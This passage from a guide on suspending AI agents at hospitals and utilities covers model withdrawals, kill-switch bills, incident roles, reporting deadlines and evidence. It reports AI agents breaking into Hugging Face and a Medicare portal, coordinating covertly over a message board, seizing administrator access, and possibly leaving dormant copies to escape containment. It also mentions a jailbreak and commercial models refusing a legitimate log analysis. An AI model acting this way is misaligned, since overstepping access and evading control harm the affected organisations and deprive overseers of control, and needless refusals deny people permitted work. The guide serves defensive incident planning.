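Passing one drill is weak evidence that the stop works. If the stop fails one time in ten, the hospital has a 90% chance of passing one drill and a 35% chance of passing ten in a row (0.9 to the power of 10). The chance of passing every drill falls below 5% only after 29 drills, assuming they are independent and resemble a real suspension. The hospital can automate the technical part and run it every night in the test system, so 29 passes would take about a month. The part that involves buyers and telephone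 calls is too expensive to run that often and belongs in the annual exercise.

The test system will never match the real one exactly. For example, it won't contain a supplier portal that somebody connected to the real system without recording it. The hospital should therefore also run a small drill on the live system at a quiet hour, with payments already on hold and a buyer ready to take over. It should repeat the drill whenever the agent gets a new account or tool.

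## When a provider or government withdraws the model

A deployer can lose its agent because the provider switches off the underlying model, either for its own reasons or because a government has ordered it to. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic, a US AI company, to withdraw two models it had released three days earlier.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. According to Perez, Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, but automatic filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme it ran with the government.

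At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline cited by Perez. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

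The letter arrived at 11:21 pm Paris and Berlin time. If the 90 minutes ran from then, a hospital in either city would have lost the model by 12:51 am on Saturday.

The government justified the directive by citing a demonstrated jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The directive remains unpublished, and officials disclosed no specific national-security finding. Much of what is known about their reasons therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing them down. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, can find them without a jailbreak.

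Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards were unbreakable, and it suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

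The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June. Anthropic restored access on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak.

Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption but did not describe it. The harm was probably limited because the model had been out for only three days. Few deployers would have moved essential work to it by then, and those that had could return to the model they used the week before. Withdrawing a model after a year in service would affect many more agents.

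### An agent that has lost its model

Withdrawing the model does not suspend a purchasing agent, because the agent's software and keys still work. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's software, the servers that run the model, the computer chips and the power supply. Of these, the provider typically controls only the model and the servers that run it. If the agent's software automatically switches to another model, nobody may have tested that model on purchasing.

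The hospital should therefore suspend the agent when its model is withdrawn, just as if the hospital had made the decision itself. It should also decide in advance which models, if any, the software may switch to.

If the agent had run on Fable 5 and the hospital had had no other model ready, six buyers would have had to order by hand for the twelve full working days between 12 June and 1 July. The backlog would have grown by 250 orders a day and reached 3,000 by the time the model came back, which is close to the limit of what the hospital's fallback can sustain. The waterworks would have been less affected because its local controller would have taken over.

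Providers also retire old models routinely, and they usually announce the date weeks or months ahead. With 60 days' notice, the hospital could run a replacement alongside the old agent, compare their orders and switch over on a quiet day. If it gets only 90 minutes' notice on a Friday night, it can do little more than suspend the agent, trace its unfinished actions and call in the buyers for Monday.

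### Who can order a withdrawal

The June directive relied on export-control power rather than an AI law. An executive order signed a week earlier had assigned AI security tasks to five senior officials, but Perez notes that none of them was involved when the government stopped an AI product. The table compares export-control power with the main AI-specific powers, two of which are only proposals.

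| Power | Who may use it, and when | Allowance for essential users | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department, on national-security grounds | None that Anthropic mentions | Used in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission, against providers of general-purpose models | None in the article | Enacted |
| Korea's informatization act, Article 60 | Head of any central agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Recipient may refuse for "good cause" | Enacted in 2020 |
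| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | State agencies, after a serious incident | None in the article | In force since March 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after a defined incident | Rule-makers must consider disruption to critical infrastructure | In a House committee |
| California's recommendations | State authorities, in an emergency | Shutdown only as a last resort | No law yet |

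Korea's provision is unusual because agencies can send requests to users as well as providers, so a Korean hospital could itself be asked to shut down its agent. If the shutdown would harm patients, the hospital might argue that it has good cause to refuse, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. Perez doubts that the provision would work in a real emergency, because it spreads the power across the whole central government with no dedicated body to use it.

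European law can allow more time. When a national authority finds that an AI system breaks the AI Act, it gives the operator at most fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The full three weeks is enough for a prepared hospital to bring in a substitute. The UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other US proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November and Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

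The 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to stop running the model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the company would carry out the order, because the department would have no direct access to its servers.

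The Secretary may give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
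- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last kind has no minimum level of harm, and one of the bill's examples is a system that disobeys its operator in a critical infrastructure setting. Under a literal reading, if one pumping agent at one utility ignored an instruction, the Secretary could act against its underlying model, which thousands of other deployers use. The action would have to be proportionate, so a court might well reject a complete shutdown. None of the four kinds clearly fits the June case, where people had found a way around a model's safeguards, so the government may keep using export controls for such cases even if Congress passes the bill.

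Deployers get little protection. The company must notify users "to the extent practicable", but only after the order is issued. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force during that time, so a mistaken order could leave a hospital without its model for a week. The hospital can't petition the Secretary under this procedure, and the company has a strong reason to comply before contesting the order, because defying it can cost $20 million a day.

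The Secretary would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. For each order, however, the text requires only that it be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and does not mention the harm a stop could cause. There is no exemption for hospitals or utilities. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to consider that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

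In Computer Weekly, a critic named Marlin objects that nobody has defined who decides, how quickly, or what happens when a false alarm "takes down something critical". Marlin adds that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract criminals, who might steal it or fake an order. An attacker could similarly forge a withdrawal notice to make a deployer stop a healthy agent or switch to a "replacement" that the attacker controls.

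Several other proposals were before Congress in the autumn of 2026. Common Dreams reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines on deploying agents safely. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a new federal department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee when the article appeared. Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*, writes that the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's attempt to speed up a bill requiring developers to install an emergency stop.

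Two further plans appeared in the same week of November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It also describes California's recommendations, which include a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI objects that both standards require judgement and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would meet them.

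*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* ("California moves to wrest the AI off switch from companies"), in the United Arab Emirates newspaper Al Bayan, reports that under the Californian plan the developer would have to contain the problem first. The state would step in only if there was a grave danger, such as a threat to lives or a major cyberattack, and the developer could not or would not act. An order would remain in force during a court appeal. Developers would also have to prepare procedures with cloud companies for disabling autonomous agents, and independent experts would regularly test those procedures. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

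### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards, international agreements and company policies for rules on stopping. Only seven contain a binding requirement: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. For example, California's act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

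No instrument in the survey fully covers how to coordinate a stop among several companies, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. None of those in force covers servers, chips or the power supply. So a government can order a provider to withdraw a model, but no one has a duty to check whether the agents built on it have stopped.

The figure of seven out of forty understates how much binding law there is. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, and twelve are international agreements, technical standards or company policies, most of which could not bind anyone. Of the remaining fifteen, almost half contain a binding requirement. The survey also omits laws that were not written for AI, such as the export rules behind the June directive, so a deployer that wants to know who could withdraw its model has to check those laws too.

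### Should hospitals and utilities keep access?

One way to protect essential services would be to exempt them from the withdrawal, so that a hospital could keep using a model after other users lost access. The objection is that a dangerous system would then keep running where it could do the most harm.

Which argument is stronger depends on the danger. In June, the government worried that people might misuse Fable to find weaknesses in software. A hospital agent that orders gloves adds almost nothing to that danger, so an exemption would have been reasonable. The AI Kill Switch Act is mostly about models that deceive or disobey the people in charge of them. If officials suspect a model of doing this, a hospital's payments and a town's pumps are among the first things they should remove from its control.

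Exemptions also have practical problems. The provider would have to know which accounts belong to essential services, and in June Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from foreigners in the time available. A key stolen from a hospital would be worth far more to an attacker if few others still worked. A hospital that expects an exemption also has less reason to pay for trained buyers.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) instead proposes making the stop less harmful. The paper deals with catastrophes in which AI systems escape everyone's control, and it considers responses as drastic as shutting down networks and even the power supply. It calls for "resilience to containment measures", meaning preparations that limit the damage an emergency stop does. The priorities include food, pharmaceutical supply chains and backup power. Gruetzemacher argues that officials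 are more likely to order a stop when one is needed if they know the harm will be manageable.

The same reasoning applies to withdrawing a single model. Suppose officials believe that a suspect model would do €10 billion of damage if their suspicion is right, and that stopping it would cost unprepared services €1 billion. Stopping it is then worthwhile if the probability that they are right is above 10%. If hospitals and utilities have fallbacks that reduce the cost to €100 million, the threshold drops to 1%.

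A drawback is that officials who act on weaker evidence will order more needless stops, and the prepared hospital will have to endure them. If each stop does a tenth as much harm, the hospital is still better off as long as stops are less than ten times as frequent. Preparation also takes years, and a model may be withdrawn before a small utility has finished.

For such a utility, a short and limited exemption is easier to defend than a general one. The provider could keep the model available for 72 hours, for example, to read records and draft orders, with a person approving each action. Even this would be unwise if the model may be working against its operators. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system could leave dormant copies of itself and restart when containment loosens, and a hospital exempt from the withdrawal would give it a place to run.

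### Contract terms for the loss of a model

A contract can settle much of how a withdrawal is handled, though it can't override a government order, and a provider with 90 minutes to comply can't give 60 days' notice. The hospital might ask for the following terms.

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice | At least 60 days before a planned retirement, and a call to the duty manager within 15 minutes of a decision to comply with an order |
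| Reason | Whether the provider suspects the model itself or only misuse by outsiders, as far as the law lets it say |
| Emergency contacts | Two named people on each side, reachable at night, with an agreed way to verify who is calling |
| Export | A monthly copy of the agent's instructions, settings, approval limits and task history, in a format other software can read |
| Tested substitute | A named second model, which both sides test regularly on the hospital's own work |
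| Help with exit | Technical staff for 60 days, at a price agreed in advance |

The amount of work a withdrawal creates depends on the reason for it. If the model was withdrawn because outsiders misused it, the orders it placed for the hospital are probably sound. If the provider suspects a problem with the model itself, buyers have to recheck recent orders and payments, and shouldn't rely on the model's remaining drafts.

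A hospital often buys its agent from a software company, which rents the model from a provider through a cloud service. When the provider withdraws the model, it notifies the software company, and the hospital may not find out until orders stop. The hospital's contract should require the software company to pass on any notice immediately, name the model and cloud service it uses, and ask the hospital before changing either.

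Exported settings are useful only if they work with another model. Instructions written for one model may produce different results with another, so the hospital should test the substitute before the original model is withdrawn. Each month, it could run 200 past orders through the substitute and compare the results with what its buyers approved. If the substitute got four wrong, or 2%, it would make an average of 2.4 mistakes on 120 essential orders a day, which is more than the hospital's limit of two. It could still draft orders for buyers to check, but it wouldn't be ready to replace the agent.

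A large provider is unlikely to negotiate with a single hospital. Hospitals have a better chance of getting these terms if they buy together or make the terms a condition of their tender. If the provider refuses, a hospital can still do a lot by itself, such as keeping its own copies of the settings and paying for access to a second model.

### Substitutes that fail together

A second model from the same provider would have worked as a backup in June, because the directive did not cover Anthropic's other models. It would not help if the provider went bankrupt or if an order covered everything it sells. Two models from different companies can also become unavailable at the same time if the hospital reaches both through the same cloud account. The agent's own software may also run in that account, in which case the agent cannot use either model until the hospital restores the account.

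A shared jurisdiction is easier to overlook. In the same month as the Fable directive, OpenAI complied under protest with a US government request to delay the release of GPT-5.6. A hospital that had planned to switch from Fable to GPT-5.6 might have had to wait until July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks might let a provider keep serving Americans under a similar directive, but they would not help a hospital in Lyon.

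Shared causes can make it much more likely that the main model and its substitute are unavailable at the same time. Suppose each is unavailable on 2% of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on 0.04% of days, or about one day in seven years. If half of the main model's failures have a cause that also takes out the substitute, both are down on at least 1% of days, or three or four days a year.

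The hospital can avoid many shared causes by running an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run on their own machines. No provider can switch it off remotely. Marlin considers such copies a weakness of any US kill switch because no order can reach them, and California's report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable. For the same reason, a copy is useful to a hospital that has lost its provider. But the hospital needs suitable hardware and staff who can maintain the model, and no provider watches for misuse. The hospital would also have to shut the model down itself if a serious flaw came to light.

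Before relying on a substitute, the hospital should list the company, cloud service and country behind each model and behind any software connecting the models to its purchasing system. If an entry appears more than once, the hospital should check which of its fallbacks would still work without it.

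## Running and reporting the incident

Once the hospital has suspended its purchasing agent, several people have to work on the problem at once, and their jobs can conflict. A technician may disable accounts that a buyer needs to order catheters. A lawyer needs to know when the hospital first learned of an attack, because legal deadlines run from then. The hospital can settle much of this in advance by defining severity levels, naming who leads and listing whom it must notify.

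### Severity levels

A severity level determines who takes charge and how often that person has to reconsider the measures in place. The hospital might use three:

| Level | When it applies | Who leads | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff have restricted the agent and see no sign of loss | Senior buyer on duty | End of the working day |
| 2 | Staff have suspended the agent, or the hospital has lost money or data, but the minimum service is holding | Duty manager | After 4, 8 and 24 hours, then daily |
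| 3 | The minimum service is failing or soon will, or someone's life is in danger | Executive on call | Every hour |

If staff can't tell which of two levels applies, they should choose the higher one, since stepping down later costs little.

Without written criteria, whoever is on call may play down an early sign. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Responders traced it to agents using an internal system as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI is now writing severity-based triggers for behaviour such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. Such triggers might not have ended the test in June, but they would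 probably have sent the decision to someone more senior.

### Separate leads for containment and continuity

The duty manager who declares a Level 2 incident becomes the incident lead. She appoints a containment lead from IT security, who removes the agent's access and traces what it did. She also appoints a continuity lead, normally the head of purchasing, who keeps the 120 essential daily orders going. A fourth person handles outside calls and legal reports.

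Containment and continuity each need someone's full attention in the first hours. Their goals also conflict, because the containment lead wants every login closed and the continuity lead wants the buyers' logins left open. Two people can discuss that trade-off openly, whereas one person doing both jobs would have to make it alone and in a hurry, and would probably favour the job they know better.

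If the other two leads disagree, the incident lead has ten minutes to decide, under rules the hospital has agreed beforehand. Payments stay blocked while she decides. Neither of the other leads may take a step that would push the service below its minimum without her approval.

Wang and Liu distinguish organisations in which one person has the final authority to accept a risk from those in which several independent people must all agree. An incident calls for one person with that authority, because a group could deadlock while the water tower drains. Requiring several people to agree makes more sense when deciding whether to return the agent's authority, because there is then time to discuss disagreements.

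At the waterworks, the shift operator leads on continuity and a control engineer leads on containment. If the engineer wants to isolate a server that also runs the operators' display, the utility's duty manager could allow it once a colleague with a radio is at the tower's pressure gauge.

A small hospital may have only two suitable people at night. The incident lead can then also lead on continuity, but she would be judging her own disputes with the containment lead. If they disagree, they should call the executive on duty.

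### The decision log and fixed reviews

Each entry in the decision log gives the time, the decision, who made it, what that person knew and when someone will reconsider it. Whoever takes over in the evening can then see why a supplier's portal is closed. The log also helps prove when the hospital learned of the attack, although the technical records need separate protection.

A log can pass warnings from one team to another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Their teams fixed the faults they had found, the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the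 internet the next day. If those leaders had read earlier log entries about the same agents, they might have paused the tests for longer.

Fixed review times keep the head of the agent project from asking every half hour to lift the suspension. They also keep staff from extending it out of habit while the backlog grows. At each review, the incident lead asks whether anyone has explained the trigger, whether the minimum service is being maintained, and whether a narrower measure would now be enough. If nobody has explained the trigger, the suspension continues.

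### The first 24 hours at the hospital

In this invented example, the trouble starts on a Tuesday.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | A clerk notices new bank details for a long-standing supplier. A buyer holds all new payments (Level 1). |
| 09:58 | The supplier, called back on the number on file, denies having changed its details. |
| 10:00 | The duty manager suspends the agent, declares Level 2 and names the leads. |
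| 10:10 | A finance officer asks the bank to hold the payments due to leave at noon. |
| 10:30 | Six buyers start work. By 10:48 they have checked and released the 18 essential orders among the 60 that staff froze. |
| 11:40 | The bank confirms the hold. It also reports that €60,000 went to the forged account on Monday. |
| 13:00 | The containment lead wants to reset all supplier-portal passwords, which would lock the buyers out for an hour. The continuity lead objects, because orders for next-day delivery close at 15:00. The incident lead sets the reset for 15:15. |
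| 14:00 | First review. Nobody knows yet how the attacker reached the agent, so the suspension continues. |
| 16:00 | The containment lead finds that the attacker could read the agent's mailbox, which contains patients' names on orders for custom implants. |
| 16:30 | The buyers finish the day's essential orders. |
| 18:00 | Second review. The night site manager reads the log and takes over as incident lead. |
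| 02:00 | A technician confirms that the agent's nightly reordering job has not run. |
| 09:00 | The hospital sends its first report to the national authority. |
| 10:00 | Third review, with the duty manager back in charge. |

Delaying the password reset gives the attacker two more hours in which a stolen password might work. The incident lead accepts this risk because a buyer can cancel a false order before it ships, whereas missing the 15:00 deadline would use up the one day a catheter order can wait. She asks the main suppliers to call before shipping anything unusual.

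Tuesday's workload is lighter than a full day's. The agent had already sent 24 of the 120 essential orders before 10:00, and the buyers released 18 from the frozen queue, which left 78, or 13 per buyer. Each order takes 24 minutes, including the check for duplicates, so each buyer needs five hours and 12 minutes. With half an hour for lunch, the buyers finish at 16:30.

On Wednesday the six buyers face all 120 orders but can place only about 112 in a normal day. The continuity lead should raise this at the 18:00 review, while there is still time to arrange overtime. About half an hour from each buyer would cover the gap. The backlog of 224 less urgent orders can wait for now.

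### Reporting deadlines

Several laws require organisations to report serious incidents, and the reporting deadline starts at a different point under each. The table also includes the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because an agent's mailbox or records often contain personal data.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Covered organisations, including most larger hospitals and water suppliers, to the national cyber response team or authority | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | Yes, through national laws |
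| DORA, Article 19 | Banks and other financial firms, to their supervisor | Classifying an IT incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that | Yes, since January 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data, to the data protection authority | Becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Yes |
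| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority | The provider or deployer becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 if someone may have died, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, probably not before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Becoming aware of their model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | Yes, since August 2025 |
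| NERC CIP-008 | North American grid companies with high- or medium-impact control systems, to the industry's information-sharing centre and, in the US, CISA | Determining that an incident is reportable | 1 hour, or the end of the next day for a mere attempt | Yes |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations, to CISA | Reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred, or paying a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | No final rule as of 4 September 2026 |

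The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) dates from 2022 but leaves the details to a CISA rule. Nobody has to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect, so US operators should check for one. The deadline for the rule slipped from October 2025 to May 2026, according to the US law firm Alston & Bird. In July, CISA expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule was still unpublished on 4 September, when Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that it might "finally be taking shape".

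It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. The European Commission's draft guidance on the article gave August 2026 as the start date, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has nothing to apply to until the rules that define those systems take effect.

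Even then, the two-day deadline may rarely apply. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the condition as a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If a town loses its water for six hours, the disruption is serious but arguably not irreversible. The Commission's draft would also leave most incidents in sectors covered by NIS2 to the NIS2 rules. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Article 73 would then require reports only of fundamental rights violations in those sectors.

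Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires model providers to report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

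### One event, several clocks

The NIS2 clock starts at 11:40 on Tuesday if that is when the hospital became aware of a significant incident. The early warning is then due by 11:40 on Wednesday and the fuller notification by 11:40 on Friday. A regulator might say that the hospital knew at 09:58, when the supplier denied the change, but sending the early warning at 09:00 on Wednesday meets the deadline either way. The GDPR clock starts at 16:00 on Tuesday, when the hospital learns about the patients' names, and runs out at 16:00 on Friday.

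More reporting deadlines apply if several organisations use the same agent service. Suppose a hospital, a European bank and a US grid company all learn at noon on Monday that an attacker has been acting through the service. The grid company immediately decides that the incident is reportable, so its report is due at 13:00. The bank classifies the incident as major at 15:00 and must report by 19:00. The hospital's early warning is due at noon on Tuesday. If the attacker also seriously breached the model provider's systems, the provider may have until Saturday to report.

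The grid company therefore has to report before the others know much. Its first report should contain only what it has established, such as when it noticed the problem and what it has switched off, and should mark the rest as unknown. The organisations should compare the times they recorded before filing longer reports, since authorities will notice if three accounts of one attack disagree. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations file several of the EU reports through one portal.

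An agent's mistake may not trigger a reporting deadline. NIS2 covers events that compromise data or services in IT systems, and it is unclear whether this includes an authorised agent ordering the wrong catheters. The hospital might report such an error anyway, because other hospitals may use the same agent.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

The OpenAI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had contained the intrusion, reported it to the police and could not tell which AI model was behind it. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

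OpenAI's technical report says the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. At the time, OpenAI had not yet linked the attack to its own agents. An earlier timeline, quoted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), lists the contact under 16 July. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity inside the company, and about five and a half hours later they began stopping the tests.

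On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI concluded that the two incidents were probably the same one, and announced this on 21 July.

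Reports differ on how long OpenAI took to link the intrusion to its models because they count from different points. OpenAI made the link seven days after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives five days, which is the time between the two public announcements.

The two companies could perhaps have linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 17 July, when they were already in contact. If OpenAI had asked whether its agents might be responsible, Hugging Face could have sent the server and account names, provided it had found them by then. Two days later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so the delay probably did harm.

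A hospital that suspects someone else's agent should send the likely operators' security teams a short list of account names, network addresses and times. It should do this privately, because publishing the list could warn a real attacker. A company that runs thousands of agents should search its own logs whenever it hears of a similar attack, without waiting to be asked.

Hugging Face's staff also had trouble using AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The commercial models they tried first refused, because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines and finished the analysis in hours. A hospital that plans to use AI in an investigation should find out beforehand whether its provider allows this.

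### The Medicare portal and the unread email

In the other case, the affected organisation did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States, the date some reports give), the agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

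OpenAI discovered its agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government medical statistics portal while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister but did not mention it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* ("OpenAI's AI agent gains unauthorised access to Australian government medical statistics portal") (2026).

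At 2:42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where members of the public report security flaws. The email referred to a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had read internal files and written a small test file. Agency staff first saw the email in a routine check at 2:12 pm the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

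Eighty-three days passed between the agent's access and OpenAI's email. Apparently nobody knew about the access for the first 54 days. OpenAI then took another 29 days to send the email, which was the largest easily avoidable delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly criticised this delay and, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

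Slow incident reporting is common outside AI companies too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency had known about 117 of them (71%) for at least 50 days before reporting them.

Reporting deadlines like those in the table would not have solved this problem. Most of them apply to the organisation under attack and start when it becomes aware of the incident, but Services Australia did not become aware. OpenAI did know, but none of the rules in the table clearly requires an agent's operator to warn an organisation whose systems the agent has entered. Legislators could close this gap by requiring operators to notify the affected organisation within, say, 72 hours of discovering the access.

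The hospital could be in OpenAI's position, because its agent has logins to a dozen supplier portals and might open files there that it shouldn't. For each portal, the hospital should have the phone number of someone responsible for security. If the agent oversteps, a member of staff should call that number, say plainly that the hospital's agent entered the system, and follow up in writing with the times, the account and the files involved. If nobody confirms receipt within an hour, staff should call the national cyber security agency. Someone should also read the hospital's own security mailbox every day, including weekends.

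### Suppliers, bidders, patients and other users

Suspension includes calling the bank and suppliers about orders already sent. Suppliers also need to know who will place new orders. An attacker who hears about the incident may pose as a buyer and order goods to a new address, so suppliers should call back on a known number before accepting any change.

If the agent helped with a tender, for example by comparing offers, the hospital should give all bidders the same information at the same time, because EU procurement law requires equal treatment. Telling one bidder on Monday that the deadline will move and the others on Thursday would treat them unequally. If the agent has already ranked the offers, staff should repeat the evaluation before signing a contract. EU law usually requires a pause of at least ten days between announcing the winner and signing, and the hospital can extend it.

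Patients need to know if the hospital has to postpone their operation, but not if a glove order is late. The GDPR also requires the hospital to tell them if the attacker's access to their data is likely to put them at high risk. A water utility should warn hospitals and the fire service first, then residents, before pressure drops and while they can still fill containers.

The easiest group to forget is those who use the agent's output, such as the theatre planners and other agents that rely on its records. The containment lead should mark as unverified every record the agent has changed since the earliest suspicious date. Staff also have to tell the people who run the connected programs, because a program will usually ignore the mark unless someone has set it to check.

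Early notices are often wrong, so each should state when the next is due. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice about Hugging Face on 21 July and added a dated update to the same page on 29 July. Perez notes that the initial account described a single system straying from its task, while reports in late August described about 1,200 agents. A dated correction on the original page lets a supplier who acted on the first version see what changed.

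### Closing the incident

The incident lead can close the incident once staff have confirmed, using evidence from outside the agent, that its activity has stopped, the minimum service is stable, and every unfinished action and outstanding report has a named person and a date. The agent can remain suspended after the incident closes.

A few days without new findings are weak grounds for closing an incident. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind most of the intrusion, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The hospital could keep the incident open at Level 1 for two weeks after the last new finding, with one person checking the alerts each day.

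## Preserving evidence

By the end of the first day, the hospital knows that €60,000 went to a forged account and that an attacker could read the agent's mailbox. It doesn't yet know why the agent accepted the new bank details, or what else it changed. The answers are in records spread across the hospital, its suppliers, the bank and the model provider. Some of these records disappear when a technician stops the agent's software, and others within a day or a month.

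### What an investigator has to reconstruct

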